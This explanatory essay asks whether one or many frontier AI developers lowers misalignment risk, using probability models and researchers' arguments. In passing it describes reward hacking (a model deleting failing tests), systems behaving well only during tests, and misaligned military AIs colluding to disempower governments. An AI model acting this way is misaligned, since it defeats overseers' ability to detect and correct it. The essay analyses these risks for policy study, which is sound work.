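# What decides whether one AI developer or many lowers the risk of misalignment

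## Why would the number of AI developers affect the risk of misalignment?

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The danger considered here is misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Some people who study the dangers of these systems think the world would be safer if one developer, or very few, held the lead, while others would rather see many developers keep pace with one another. The disagreement matters to governments because they can raise or lower the number of developers by merging national efforts into a single project, funding newcomers, or restricting who may buy the necessary chips.

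### Developers, misalignment and the two arrangements

A frontier developer is a company or state project whose models (the trained programs at the core of AI systems) are among the most capable in existence. These developers run large numbers of specialised chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), a set of estimates from a research group that tracks the industry, lists three uses for them: research, training new models, and running finished models for customers. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in 2023. Such costs explain much of why there are so few frontier developers. Developers don't have to own their chips, though. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of theirs from cloud companies, including Google, which competes with both.

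Suppose a company trains a model to repair faulty software and rewards it whenever the automatic tests pass. The company wants working software, but a model that learns to delete the failing tests earns the same reward, and nobody notices until the software breaks. This kind of misalignment is a nuisance in a coding model, but it would be far worse in a system that ran a power grid or an army and had learned in the same way to earn rewards by whatever means worked, including hiding what it was doing. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that the way developers are likely to train such systems could easily create incentives to undermine human control.

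Here, a developer fails if it both builds and uses a dangerously misaligned system. A company that finds the fault in testing and shelves the system has not failed. A failure does not necessarily end in catastrophe, because someone may contain the system in time.

Concentration means that one developer, or very few, builds the most capable AI systems, while diffusion means that many independent developers build systems of roughly comparable capability. Older writing uses "unipolar" and "multipolar" for much the same contrast. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay setting out work that the nonprofit Foresight Institute would like to fund, treats these as ends of a spectrum. The unipolar extreme is a single superintelligent system, under one global authority, that polices everyone else. The multipolar extreme is a varied network of AI agents, people and mixtures of the two that cooperate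 under shared rules and institutions. A world in which a few governments each run a national project lies in between. The older terms are broader because they describe who governs as well as who builds.

What matters here is the number of developers, not the number of AI systems in use. If one developer runs millions of copies of a model, development is still concentrated, and any flaw that training put into the model will be in every copy. A firm that builds a product on another company's model doesn't count as an additional developer.

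### Two opposed intuitions

Training a very capable AI system carries some risk of producing a misaligned one, so each additional developer that trains such a system adds to the total risk. If a single misaligned system is enough to do irreparable harm, nine careful developers can't make up for a tenth that fails. If each developer's chance of failure is small and independent of the others', adding a second developer of the same quality roughly doubles the chance that at least one fails. A new developer may also make the others less safe. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note on whether to merge Western efforts to build human-level AI, points out that projects with competitors have reason to move fast, perhaps fast enough to neglect safety. Researchers call this incentive race pressure, and Cotra writes that a tighter race leaves less slack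 for making systems safe. More developers can also mean more places from which a thief could steal a model, but a single large project would attract more determined thieves, and Forethought is unsure which effect is larger.

Each additional developer is also another check on disasters caused by the others. A lone developer has one safety team with one set of blind spots, and if that team misses a fault, no outsider has a comparable system for finding or countering it. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists such single points of failure among the dangers of a unipolar arrangement. It adds that one organisation would typically put less effort into attacking its own systems to find flaws than many rivals would, so a deceptive system would be more likely to escape detection. The essay asserts this without demonstrating it, but Forethought offers a plausible mechanism, since competitors have both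 the expertise and the motive to expose one another's malpractice. Rivals could matter even more after a failure than before it. Cotra compares defending against AI to police work, in which officers need cars to catch criminals who have cars. If one company's AI were vastly stronger than everyone else's, people would have to rely on that AI for protection against itself.

The two intuitions are mostly about different events, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. The first is about the chance that at least one developer fails, while the second is about the chance that all of them fail and how bad things get when only some do. Other things equal, adding developers raises the first chance and lowers the second, so whether someone thinks more developers lower the risk depends heavily on which event she considers the catastrophe.

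Each intuition also depends on an assumption that could be false. The intuition that more developers mean more chances of disaster depends on one failure being enough to cause it, which it may not be if the other developers' systems can hold the bad one in check. The intuition that more developers mean more checks depends on those other systems being on the human side. Cotra describes a case in which they are not. The AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries are both severely misaligned, and they cooperate to disempower both governments even though their goals differ, so the second developer's system helps the first instead of checking it.

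Much of the published case against a single developer concerns a danger other than misalignment, the power it would give the people in charge. An AI system that faithfully obeyed its owner would be no less useful to an owner planning a coup. Cotra says the situation would be precarious even if misalignment were not an issue. She notes that keeping several companies equally matched would guard against unaccountable power, but that this is in tension with lowering the risk that AI systems themselves take over. Concentration of human power bears on the choice between one developer and many only where analysts weigh it against misalignment, as Forethought does in tentatively concluding against centralisation.

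### The field in late 2026

By the strictest count, there are three frontier developers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose newest flagship models are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, biology and finance, but found it poor at software engineering. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general index of model progress and ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first among publicly available models on 3 December. Different leaders on two respectable measures suggest that the top models are close together, and the three companies have stayed within a few months of one another for some years.

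Epoch AI believes that five developers had more computing power than any others in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI business, which Gul lists under its older name, xAI). But more computing power doesn't guarantee more capable AI. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported in August that Musk's company and Meta were regaining ground, and quoted a portfolio manager who would not say that they had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic.

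One count of AI developers is the six firms that signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists executives of SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia at the meeting. Nvidia is best known for selling chips to the other five, though it also builds models. Amazon builds models too but was not among the six.

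All of these companies are American. Chinese developers are much harder to count. Gul says dozens of Chinese companies have competitive models and names more than a dozen, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. Some come from other industries. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and Meituan, a food-delivery company, joined them in June 2026 with a model trained entirely on Chinese chips. Within weeks, that model was in the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

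A model's high place on a marketplace shows that customers like it at its price, not that it rivals the best models, so this doesn't mean there are dozens of frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Still, it accepts that a developer with modest resources belongs at the frontier if its models are globally competitive, and gives the leading Chinese laboratories as its example. It says its own list of five developers is American largely because its researchers know the American industry better.

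Moonshot AI has the strongest claim to a place. When the company launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model a score of 55. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that this beat Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, each on 53, and trailed only Claude Opus 5.5, on 58. No open-weight model had come so near the top before. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour), so anyone can run a copy. Moonshot AI published Kimi's parameters on 4 November.

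The American companies have released stronger models since, and the best open-weight models are still some months behind. Kimi is roughly three months behind by Raschka's measure, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking skills at six or seven months. Raschka adds that the real gap could be larger, because the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. China's lead in open-weight models is fairly new. Lambert (2026) recalls in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the open models people talked about used to be almost always Meta's Llama series, but over the year to February 2026 they all came from China.

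Three developers are at the very top, two more have comparable computing power, and at least one Chinese company is within a few months of them, with many more behind it. The field is therefore only partly concentrated. Gul counts China's large number of AI companies as a strength, because the country would stay at the frontier even if one or two of them made serious mistakes. For misalignment, the number is less reassuring, because if one or two of those companies slowed down out of caution, the rest would carry on. The field may also become more concentrated, even if no developer leaves it. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a lead of a few months will turn into a vast lead in capability once AI greatly speeds up AI research.

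### Five quantities

Whether a field like this one is safer than a field with a single leader depends on five quantities.

1. The per-developer failure probability, written *p*, is the chance that a given developer builds and uses a dangerously misaligned system.
2. The correlation of failures is how far one developer's failure makes another's more likely, on a scale from 0, where the failures are independent, to 1, where all developers fail or none does.
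3. The leader's head start counts both for its length, or lead time, which is how long a follower needs to reach the capability the leader has now, and for its use, since the leader can slow down and do safety work or press on.
4. Containment is the power of well-behaved AI systems to stop a misaligned one, and it turns largely on the offence-defence balance, which is how the effort or time needed to attack compares with that needed to defend.
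5. Severity is the harm that one failure does before anyone responds to it.

Some of these quantities depend on the number of developers. Race pressure may raise *p* as the number of rivals grows, and a close rival by definition shortens the leader's head start. Real cases are hard to interpret because changing the number of developers usually changes several other things too. The cleanest comparison holds *p* fixed and varies only the number of developers.

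## When does the same failure rate favour one developer, and when many?

If every developer is equally likely to fail and a new rival doesn't change anyone's behaviour, five developers can be four times as dangerous as one, or less than a tenth as dangerous, depending on how many failures the world can survive. A small model illustrates this with made-up round percentages, which are not estimates of how a real company would do.

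### A model of one developer and five

Each of *n* developers fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, and *K* is the number that fail. The harm depends only on the share that fails, *K*/*n*, and the loss curve, *L*, gives the amount of harm for each share. There is no harm if no developer fails, so *L*(0) = 0, and everything is lost if they all fail, so *L*(1) = 1. In between, the curve can have any shape, as long as more failures never mean less harm.

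The risk is the expected harm, which is the harm from each possible number of failures, multiplied by the chance of that number, and added up:

expected harm = Σ P(*K* = *k*) × *L*(*k*/*n*), where P(*K* = *k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* developers out of *n*.

With a single developer, the shape of the curve makes no difference. The harm is 1 if that developer fails and 0 if it doesn't, so the risk is *p*. With five developers and *p* at 10%, there is a 59% chance that none fails, a 33% chance that exactly one does, a 7.3% chance that exactly two do, and a 0.86% chance that three or more do.

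Suppose each developer independently has a 10% chance of failing. If one failure is enough for catastrophe, the risk is 10% with one developer and 41% with five (1 − 0.9^5). If catastrophe requires a majority to fail, the risk with five falls to 0.86%. If harm is proportional to the share of developers that fail, the expected harm is 10% of the maximum in both cases, because on average a tenth of the developers fail.

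Now suppose *p* is 90%, as a pessimist about alignment might. Under the majority rule, the risk is 99.1% with five developers and 90% with one, so the rule now favours one developer instead of five. The table covers every threshold.

| What it takes for catastrophe | Risk if *p* is 10% | Risk if *p* is 90% | When five developers are safer than one |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five fails | 41% | 99.999% | Never |
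| At least two of five fail | 8.1% | 99.95% | *p* below 13% |
| At least three of five fail | 0.86% | 99.1% | *p* below 50% |
| At least four of five fail | 0.046% | 91.9% | *p* below 87% |
| All five fail | 0.001% | 59% | Always |
| A lone developer fails | 10% | 90% | |

The majority rule switches from favouring many developers to favouring one when each developer's chance of failure rises above 50%. This follows from the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 result that a majority vote of independent jurors is more reliable than one juror if each is right more than half the time, and less reliable if each is usually wrong. Adding members makes the majority more likely to do what a typical member does.

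Even if the world could survive one misaligned system but not two, many developers are not always safer than one. The row for two failures shows that five are safer than one only while *p* is below about 13%, and even at 10% the advantage is small.

When harm is proportional, one developer and five give the same average loss but a different spread of outcomes. A lone developer brings a 10% chance of losing everything, while five bring a 33% chance of losing exactly a fifth and a one-in-100,000 chance of losing everything. One of the 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had a similar spread in mind, expecting a growing ecosystem of narrow AI systems over the next five years to bring a less polarised range of outcomes than a single superintelligence, because a single system is either aligned or catastrophically misaligned. Under proportional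 harm, a smaller spread doesn't lower the risk. It does if losing everything is more than five times as bad as losing a fifth, which is a natural view of human extinction but means that harm is no longer proportional.

### The shape of the loss curve

The loss curve plots harm against the share of developers that fail. If harm were proportional to that share, the curve would be a straight diagonal from corner to corner, and the harm would always average out to *p*, the same as the risk from one developer. If the curve lies above the diagonal, every partial failure does more than proportional harm, so many developers carry a risk above *p* and one is safer. Many are safer if the curve lies below the diagonal.

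A concave curve rises steeply at first and then levels off, so it lies above the diagonal throughout, while a convex curve starts flat and steepens, so it lies below. For the convex curve *L*(*x*) = *x*², where *x* is the share of developers that fail, the expected harm is *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. With *p* at 10%, that is 10% for one developer, 2.8% for five and 1.9% for ten. The mirror-image concave curve, 2*x* − *x*², gives 10%, 17.2% and 18.1%. The convex curve still favours many developers and the concave curve still favours one when *p* is high. At 90%, one developer carries a risk of 90% on either curve, while five carry 82.8% on the convex curve and 97.2% on the concave one. The majority rule favours many developers when *p* is low and one when *p* is high, because its curve is S-shaped, below the diagonal for small shares and above it for large ones.

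With very many developers, the share that fails is close to *p*, so the expected harm is close to *L*(*p*). Having many developers therefore leads to less expected harm than having one if *L*(*p*) is less than *p*, and more if it is greater. This comparison is enough to test several of the arguments below.

A concave curve fits failures in which a single misaligned system can do most of the damage. If one releases an engineered pathogen that kills nearly everyone, a second can't add much. A convex curve fits a world in which well-behaved AI systems hold misaligned ones in check until there are too many. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on futures with one dominant AI or many roughly equal ones, describes both cases. If attack is much easier than defence, one misaligned AI can do immense damage or even take over. If defence has the edge, or the two are about even, the other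 AIs can contain it and shut it down, provided that a high enough proportion of them are aligned. The essay compares this containment with the way societies live with criminals and sociopaths. The comparison suggests a convex curve, provided that the defenders have technology to match the attackers', like the police with cars in Cotra's analogy.

Counting developers also treats them as equally capable, which they may not be. Suppose one company has 60% of the world's AI capability and four rivals have 10% each, and catastrophe requires that systems with more than half the capability be misaligned. This happens only if the big company fails, and its failure alone is enough, so at a *p* of 10% the risk is 10%, the same as if the rivals didn't exist. If the leader has 40% and the rivals 15% each, the risk drops to 3.4%, still four times the figure for five equals. So under the majority rule,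 the benefit of having many developers depends on their being roughly equal in capability. Under the one-failure rule, even a small developer adds as much risk as a large one, as long as its systems are capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

### If rivals make each other riskier

So far *p* has been the same for one developer as for five, but race pressure may push it up. In the model, a large enough rise would cancel the benefit of having five developers. Under the majority rule, five developers that each fail with a probability of about 25% are together as risky as one at 10%. The convex curve *L*(*x*) = *x*² happens to have the same break-even point. So on either curve, five developers would still be safer than one if competition doubled each developer's chance of failing from 10% to 20%, but not if it tripled it to 30%.

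The margin narrows quickly as failure becomes more likely. If a lone developer would fail 1% of the time, then under the majority rule each of five developers could be about ten times as likely to fail before the group lost its advantage. If a lone developer would fail 40% of the time, each of the five could fail at most about 45% of the time. So people who think alignment is fairly easy can still favour diffusion even if they expect racing to make each developer much riskier, but people who put the chance of failure near 50% can't.

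Under proportional harm, any increase in *p* makes one developer the safer choice. Under the one-failure rule, five developers would each need a failure probability of about 2.1% to match a lone developer's 10%. Competition on safety could conceivably achieve this, but it would have to make each company nearly five times safer.

### Drawing from an urn

A commenter on Forethought's research note about merging Western AI projects defended the one-failure rule by comparing possible AI systems to balls in an urn, some aligned and some misaligned. Each project draws one ball, so fewer projects mean fewer draws. The commenter wanted the world to take a misalignment risk of, say, 5% as few times as it has to. At 5% a draw, the risk is 5% with one project and 23% with five. Race pressure would increase the risk by adding misaligned balls to the urn, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

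The argument depends on the premise that one bad ball does more harm than a good ball can undo. The commenter argued that if equally well-equipped forces tried to destroy humanity and to protect it, the destroyers would win. Humans die easily and, unlike AI systems, can't be restored from a backup. They also care so much about their families that credible threats to the families of a few well-placed people might be enough to extort control. Terrorists often succeed, and assassins have killed about 8% of US presidents in office. Engineered pandemics and autonomous weapons seem easier to use than to stop.

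The assassinations show that an attacker can reach one exposed person, but the United States survived them all, which fits a convex curve. The commenter conceded that killing all of humanity with present technology would be hard. Pandemics are the better example, because a pathogen spreads by itself after a single release and the defenders have to protect everyone. If a misaligned AI could make and release a pathogen like that, the curve would be steep at the start, whatever the AI's other abilities.

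In the urn analogy, each new model is another draw, and a company trains a new one every few months. One developer that uses ten successive models, each with an independent 5% chance of being dangerously misaligned, runs a 40% risk that at least one of them is, the same as ten developers with one model each. By this argument, merging ten companies into one lowers the risk only if the merged company makes fewer risky draws. The commenter answers that a single project could inspect each ball carefully, use any aligned systems for safety research, and wait until the odds had improved before drawing again, whereas rivals have no shared process for deciding to stop. That is a reasonable argument for controlling the number of draws, but a weaker one for having a single developer if it keeps releasing models at the usual speed.

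Learning from earlier attempts can also improve the odds. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* stresses the value of "multiple shots on goal", since people have almost never solved a hard problem without trying something and seeing how it went. It argues that the alignment researchers of 2015 could not have worked out in advance how to align GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023, but that a few years of trial and error with earlier models produced methods that worked reasonably well. If *p* falls with each attempt, later draws are safer. However, people can learn this way only if they survive the early failures, so the benefit disappears under the one-failure rule, which is where the urn argument applies. A single developer could also learn much of the same by building many successive models.

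One of the Forethought note's authors offered a different reply. In the urn argument, one developer's failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, but the author suggested that one developer's success might be enough to prevent it. A responsible developer could find a way to align powerful systems and share it, or produce experimental evidence of danger that convinced everyone else to change course. The author would rather have five projects of which two had solved alignment than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The commenter thought a shared solution would have a 75% chance of making a real difference to catastrophic risk, but gave experimental evidence only a 30% chance, and doubted that companies would share such valuable secrets with competitors.

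If each developer independently has those two-in-five odds of success, its chance of failure, *p*, is 60%. With one developer, the risk is therefore 60%. With five, it is 8% if only one has to succeed and 99% if all five do. The two writers could agree about every company's competence and still differ by more than 90 percentage points on the risk.

The Forethought author thought that the good-apple view would be right by a large margin for present systems and those of the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI became superhuman and able to design weapons that could end the world. The loss curve may therefore be convex while the damage from a misaligned system is limited, and concave later on. In that case, having many developers would lower the risk at first and then increasingly raise it.

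The outcome can also depend on both the best and the worst member of a group. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* has a toy model of this, though it concerns the values of powerful people and not the safety of AI developers. In the model, one rare, highly motivated good actor can achieve a great deal, while one "destroyer" reduces the value of the future to zero. Adding people helps until the group probably includes a good actor. After that it hurts, because it mainly raises the risk of including a destroyer. Forethought considers it rather unlikely that one person could destroy so much alone, and says its estimate of how rare destroyers are is a wild guess.

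The same reasoning applies to developers. Suppose each one independently has a 40% chance of finding a solution that rescues everyone, a 10% chance of building something that destroys everyone, and a 50% chance of doing neither. If a good outcome requires that somebody finds the solution and nobody builds the destroyer, its chance is 40% with one developer, 56% with two, 60% with three, 52% with six and 35% with ten. In this example, a few developers are better than either one or many. The author who had defended the good apple came to a similar view after becoming more worried about racing, and thought that two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

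### One aligned system in ten

The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein start from a much more pessimistic assumption than the urn argument and reach the opposite conclusion. They suppose that any new AI system powerful enough to compete for control of the future has only a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. They then compare a single superintelligence that has defeated all the others, and has a 10% chance of being aligned, with a large population of superintelligences, about 10% of which are aligned. They prefer the population because humanity would be certain to have some powerful advocates. They add that people might keep some influence even without a majority on their side, as small states do when they join coalitions.

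In the model, this is a case with *p* at 90% and a very large *n*. The risk is 90% with one developer and *L*(0.9) with many. The philosophers' preference is right if and only if *L*(0.9) is below 0.9, so the aligned tenth must save more than a tenth of what is at stake. If it saves exactly a tenth, the two options tie. If it saves nothing, there is no benefit in being certain of having some advocates, and choosing many developers replaces a one-in-ten chance of safety with certain disaster.

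The argument for one developer uses a 5% failure rate and the argument for many uses 90%, yet under the majority rule each number would support the other side. At a 5% failure rate, the risk would be about 0.1% with five developers and 5% with one. At 90%, it would be 99.1% with five and 90% with one. Both arguments therefore depend on an extreme view of how many failures the world can take. The urn argument works only if almost any failure can ruin the world, and the thought experiment works only if a small minority of successes can save it.

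If only a tenth of the AI systems were aligned, they might not be able to protect anybody. They would be outnumbered nine to one, and they would have to defend people who need food, air and a narrow range of temperatures against opponents that may need none of these. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that humanity could become a civilian casualty of a long war among AI systems, even if many of the systems were on its side. Their preference for many developers is tentative, and they accept that enough persistent conflict could make relying on one developer safer. There might also be no mix of aligned and misaligned systems, if the first system can disable the others before they have defences, or if nearly all developers succeed or fail at alignment together.

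A minority would do better by bargaining than by fighting, and its success would depend on what the other nine-tenths wanted. Forethought's model includes an auction of distant resources in which most people don't bid because they care little about them. Good actors then get a share equal to their number divided by the combined number of good actors and rivals who want the same resources. If 10% of AI systems were aligned, 10% wanted the things that people need, and 80% were indifferent to those things, the aligned systems would secure half. *L*(0.9) would then be 0.5, and the population would be a much better choice. If all of the misaligned 90% were rivals, the aligned systems would secure only a tenth and the advantage would vanish. An auction also requires somebody to enforce the results, and systems with nine-tenths of the power might take the resources instead of bidding for them.

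A bolder version of the argument doesn't require any aligned systems. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of premises, found two speakers who relied on rivalry alone. They argued that powerful AI systems with conflicting interests would hold one another back and that defensive systems would be at least as smart as any attacker, so no system could dominate humanity. But a balance of power that protects AI systems from each other protects people only if some system gains from keeping people safe, and the speakers' premises include no reason why one would.

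In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) assumes that AI systems are far stronger than humans, give no weight to human welfare and want human resources. Under these assumptions, he finds that humanity is worse off with a single system than with several competing ones. If people can move between competing systems, each system has a reason to limit what it takes, because taking everything would drive away the people whose output it lives on. A single system that people can't leave takes more, but if it is patient it still leaves them something, as a far-sighted dictator taxes a country without ruining it.

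This challenges the assumption that *L*(1) is 1 for any number of developers. If every developer fails, five misaligned systems might do less harm than one. When *p* is high, a small difference would be enough to matter. If *p* were 90% under the majority rule, and competition cut the harm of a catastrophe by a tenth, the risk from five developers would fall from 99.1% to 89.2%. That is just below the 90% from one developer, whose misaligned system would still cause the full harm. Under the majority rule, a pessimist who accepted even a little of Thompson's argument could therefore stop favouring a single developer.

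There are good reasons to doubt much of it, though. It depends on people continuing to produce things that are useful to the systems and that the systems can't make more cheaply themselves, which is doubtful if the systems are better than people at every kind of work. It also depends on people being able to leave and on the rivals remaining rivals. In Cotra's scenario, misaligned American and Chinese military systems cooperate against both governments, so people have nowhere to go and two developers are no better than one.

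## Do developers fail because alignment is hard or because they are careless?

A developer that takes every known precaution may still fail, and the chance of this is its residual risk. Most developers also skip some precautions, to save time or money or because nobody in charge thinks they are necessary, and that adds to the risk. The probability that a given developer fails, *p*, is the sum of the two parts. If *p* is 30%, a government would want to know whether carelessness accounts for 25 of those points or only 5, because the remedies are different.

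### What care can remove

A developer fails if it builds a dangerously misaligned system and then uses it. The chance of failure is therefore *p* = *m* × *u*, where *m* is the chance that training produces such a system and *u* is the chance that the developer then uses it, either because its tests miss the fault or because it ignores the results.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training goes wrong 50% of the time for a careful developer and 60% of the time for a careless one. The careful developer has good tests, so it uses only one in ten of its misaligned systems, while the careless one uses half. Then suppose AI systems get better at recognising tests and behaving well during them, so that even the careful developer uses eight in ten.

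| | Careful developer's *p* | Careless developer's *p* | What care would remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests expose most misaligned systems | 5% (50% × 10%) | 30% (60% × 50%) | 25 points of 30 |
| Systems behave well during tests | 40% (50% × 80%) | 54% (60% × 90%) | 14 points of 54 |

No developer's training is worse in the second row, yet most of the careless developer's risk is now residual. Alignment can therefore be hard because developers don't know how to train an aligned system or because they can't tell whether they have trained one.

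If developers fail mainly because they are careless, it matters a great deal who leads. In the first row, a careful leader carries a sixth of the risk that a careless one does. But under the one-failure rule, replacing one of five careless developers with a careful one only lowers the risk from 83% to 77%. If all five were careful, it would be 23%. The useful policies are those that put a careful developer in the lead, make the others copy it, or reduce the race pressure that game theorists blame for much of the corner-cutting.

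When most of the risk comes from the difficulty of alignment, changing the leader lowers it much less. In the second row, the risk falls from 54% to 40%, and five careful developers together would still carry a 92% risk. Every attempt is dangerous, whoever makes it, so a government would gain more by allowing fewer attempts or by delaying them until researchers know more.

Delay helps because residual risk depends on what people know at the time. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about how high that risk is today and how quickly it would fall if they had more time. The split only makes sense for developers that use the system, since a developer could cut its own risk to zero by never using it.

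### How high is the residual risk?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose best-known figures are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, considers misalignment close to certain for superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity. In *The Problem*, a statement of the institute's case that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. They reason that AI progress won't stop at the human level, that a superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that those goals will very likely be wrong, and that a system so much stronger than people would be lethal with the wrong goals.

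None of these steps depends on who the developer is, hence the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If they are right, the number of developers hardly matters either. When one developer has a 99% chance of failing, adding four more like it barely raises the risk. The only policy that would help is to stop everyone, which is what MIRI wants.

Bensinger and colleagues point out that AI programs for the board game Go went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest within a year. If general AI crosses the human range that fast, even a careful developer will have little time to learn from systems that are clever enough to be informative but weak enough to control. The argument is about superintelligence, though, and applies much less to the systems that companies use now.

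Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, blames both the difficulty of alignment and developers' conduct. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that in lectures in Toronto in November, he worried that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Careful developers also train on scores, so they have the same problem.

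Christiano told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that he expects better grading to work for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. He put the risk of an AI takeover within a year at about 10%, and significantly higher if developers skip precautions that would slow them down. He also gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year at the present pace. If only a superintelligence could take over, the two figures imply a takeover risk of roughly 30% once one exists. They describe the whole field, not one developer, but the risk he forecasts depends so much on precautions that carelessness would deserve a large share of the blame.

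Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants laboratories to stop their work on algorithms "right now", partly because their security is weak. Thieves might steal a dangerous system that a developer had built and responsibly held back, so a developer that is careful about alignment can still fail because its security is careless.

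*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues that residual risk can never reach zero. Human values conflict and change, so developers have no fixed target. Even with a fixed target, no general procedure can certify that a system meets it in every situation. For the most general kinds of program the question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can always answer it correctly. Großmann accepts that these are worst-case results and that developers can solve narrow alignment problems. The results rule out a universal guarantee, but they are compatible with a residual risk of 50% or of one in a million. He also argues that individually aligned systems can do harm together, a danger that *p* does not include.

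### Amodei against the AI Futures Project

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the best-known case that developers can mostly avoid misalignment by being careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it, how well the developer can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. He says the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He also says Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

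Amodei also describes how one careful company could influence careless ones. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. This could spread cheap, visible precautions, but it is less likely to spread expensive ones, such as shelving a finished model.

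Amodei (2026) doesn't think present practice is enough. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, whereas today's are an almost endless source of insight.

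The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied the day after the November essay appeared. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the slowdown would probably require an international agreement. Lifland doesn't believe that researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work, and he calls the companies' plans for using AI that way nebulous. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate with China.

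Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. But they disagree about how quickly residual risk falls over time, which depends on whether lessons from today's models will hold for much more capable ones.

Amodei and Lifland may also have different standards in mind, since neither puts a number on "very small". If two more years of work cut the residual risk from 20% to 2%, Amodei could fairly call that a great reduction while Lifland still considered it nowhere near enough. The more models developers use, the lower each model's risk must be to keep the total risk small. If five developers each used four models, and each model had an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 18%. To keep the total below 1%, each model's risk would have to be about 0.05%.

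Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Amodei's view the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" and complains that he asserts it more than he argues for it. He adds that Anthropic's strategy makes no sense without it. Amodei could still be right despite his stake in the theory, and Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems. But Amodei's examples show only that care lowers the risk, not that it can nearly eliminate it. Lifland's "many years" is also a judgement, and his reply doesn't derive it from anything.

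### Do careful companies have better-behaved models?

If carelessness explained most failures, companies with better safety practices should have better-behaved models. Practices do differ. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), independent experts grade nine companies in six areas. They failed three in the July edition: the American company xAI (now SpaceXAI), the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the top scores as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, on a scale where an A is worth 4.

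Even the leader earned only a C+, so no company comes close to taking every precaution the reviewers would like, and nobody has yet observed the risk that would remain if one did. Pressure seems to be making the leading companies less careful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

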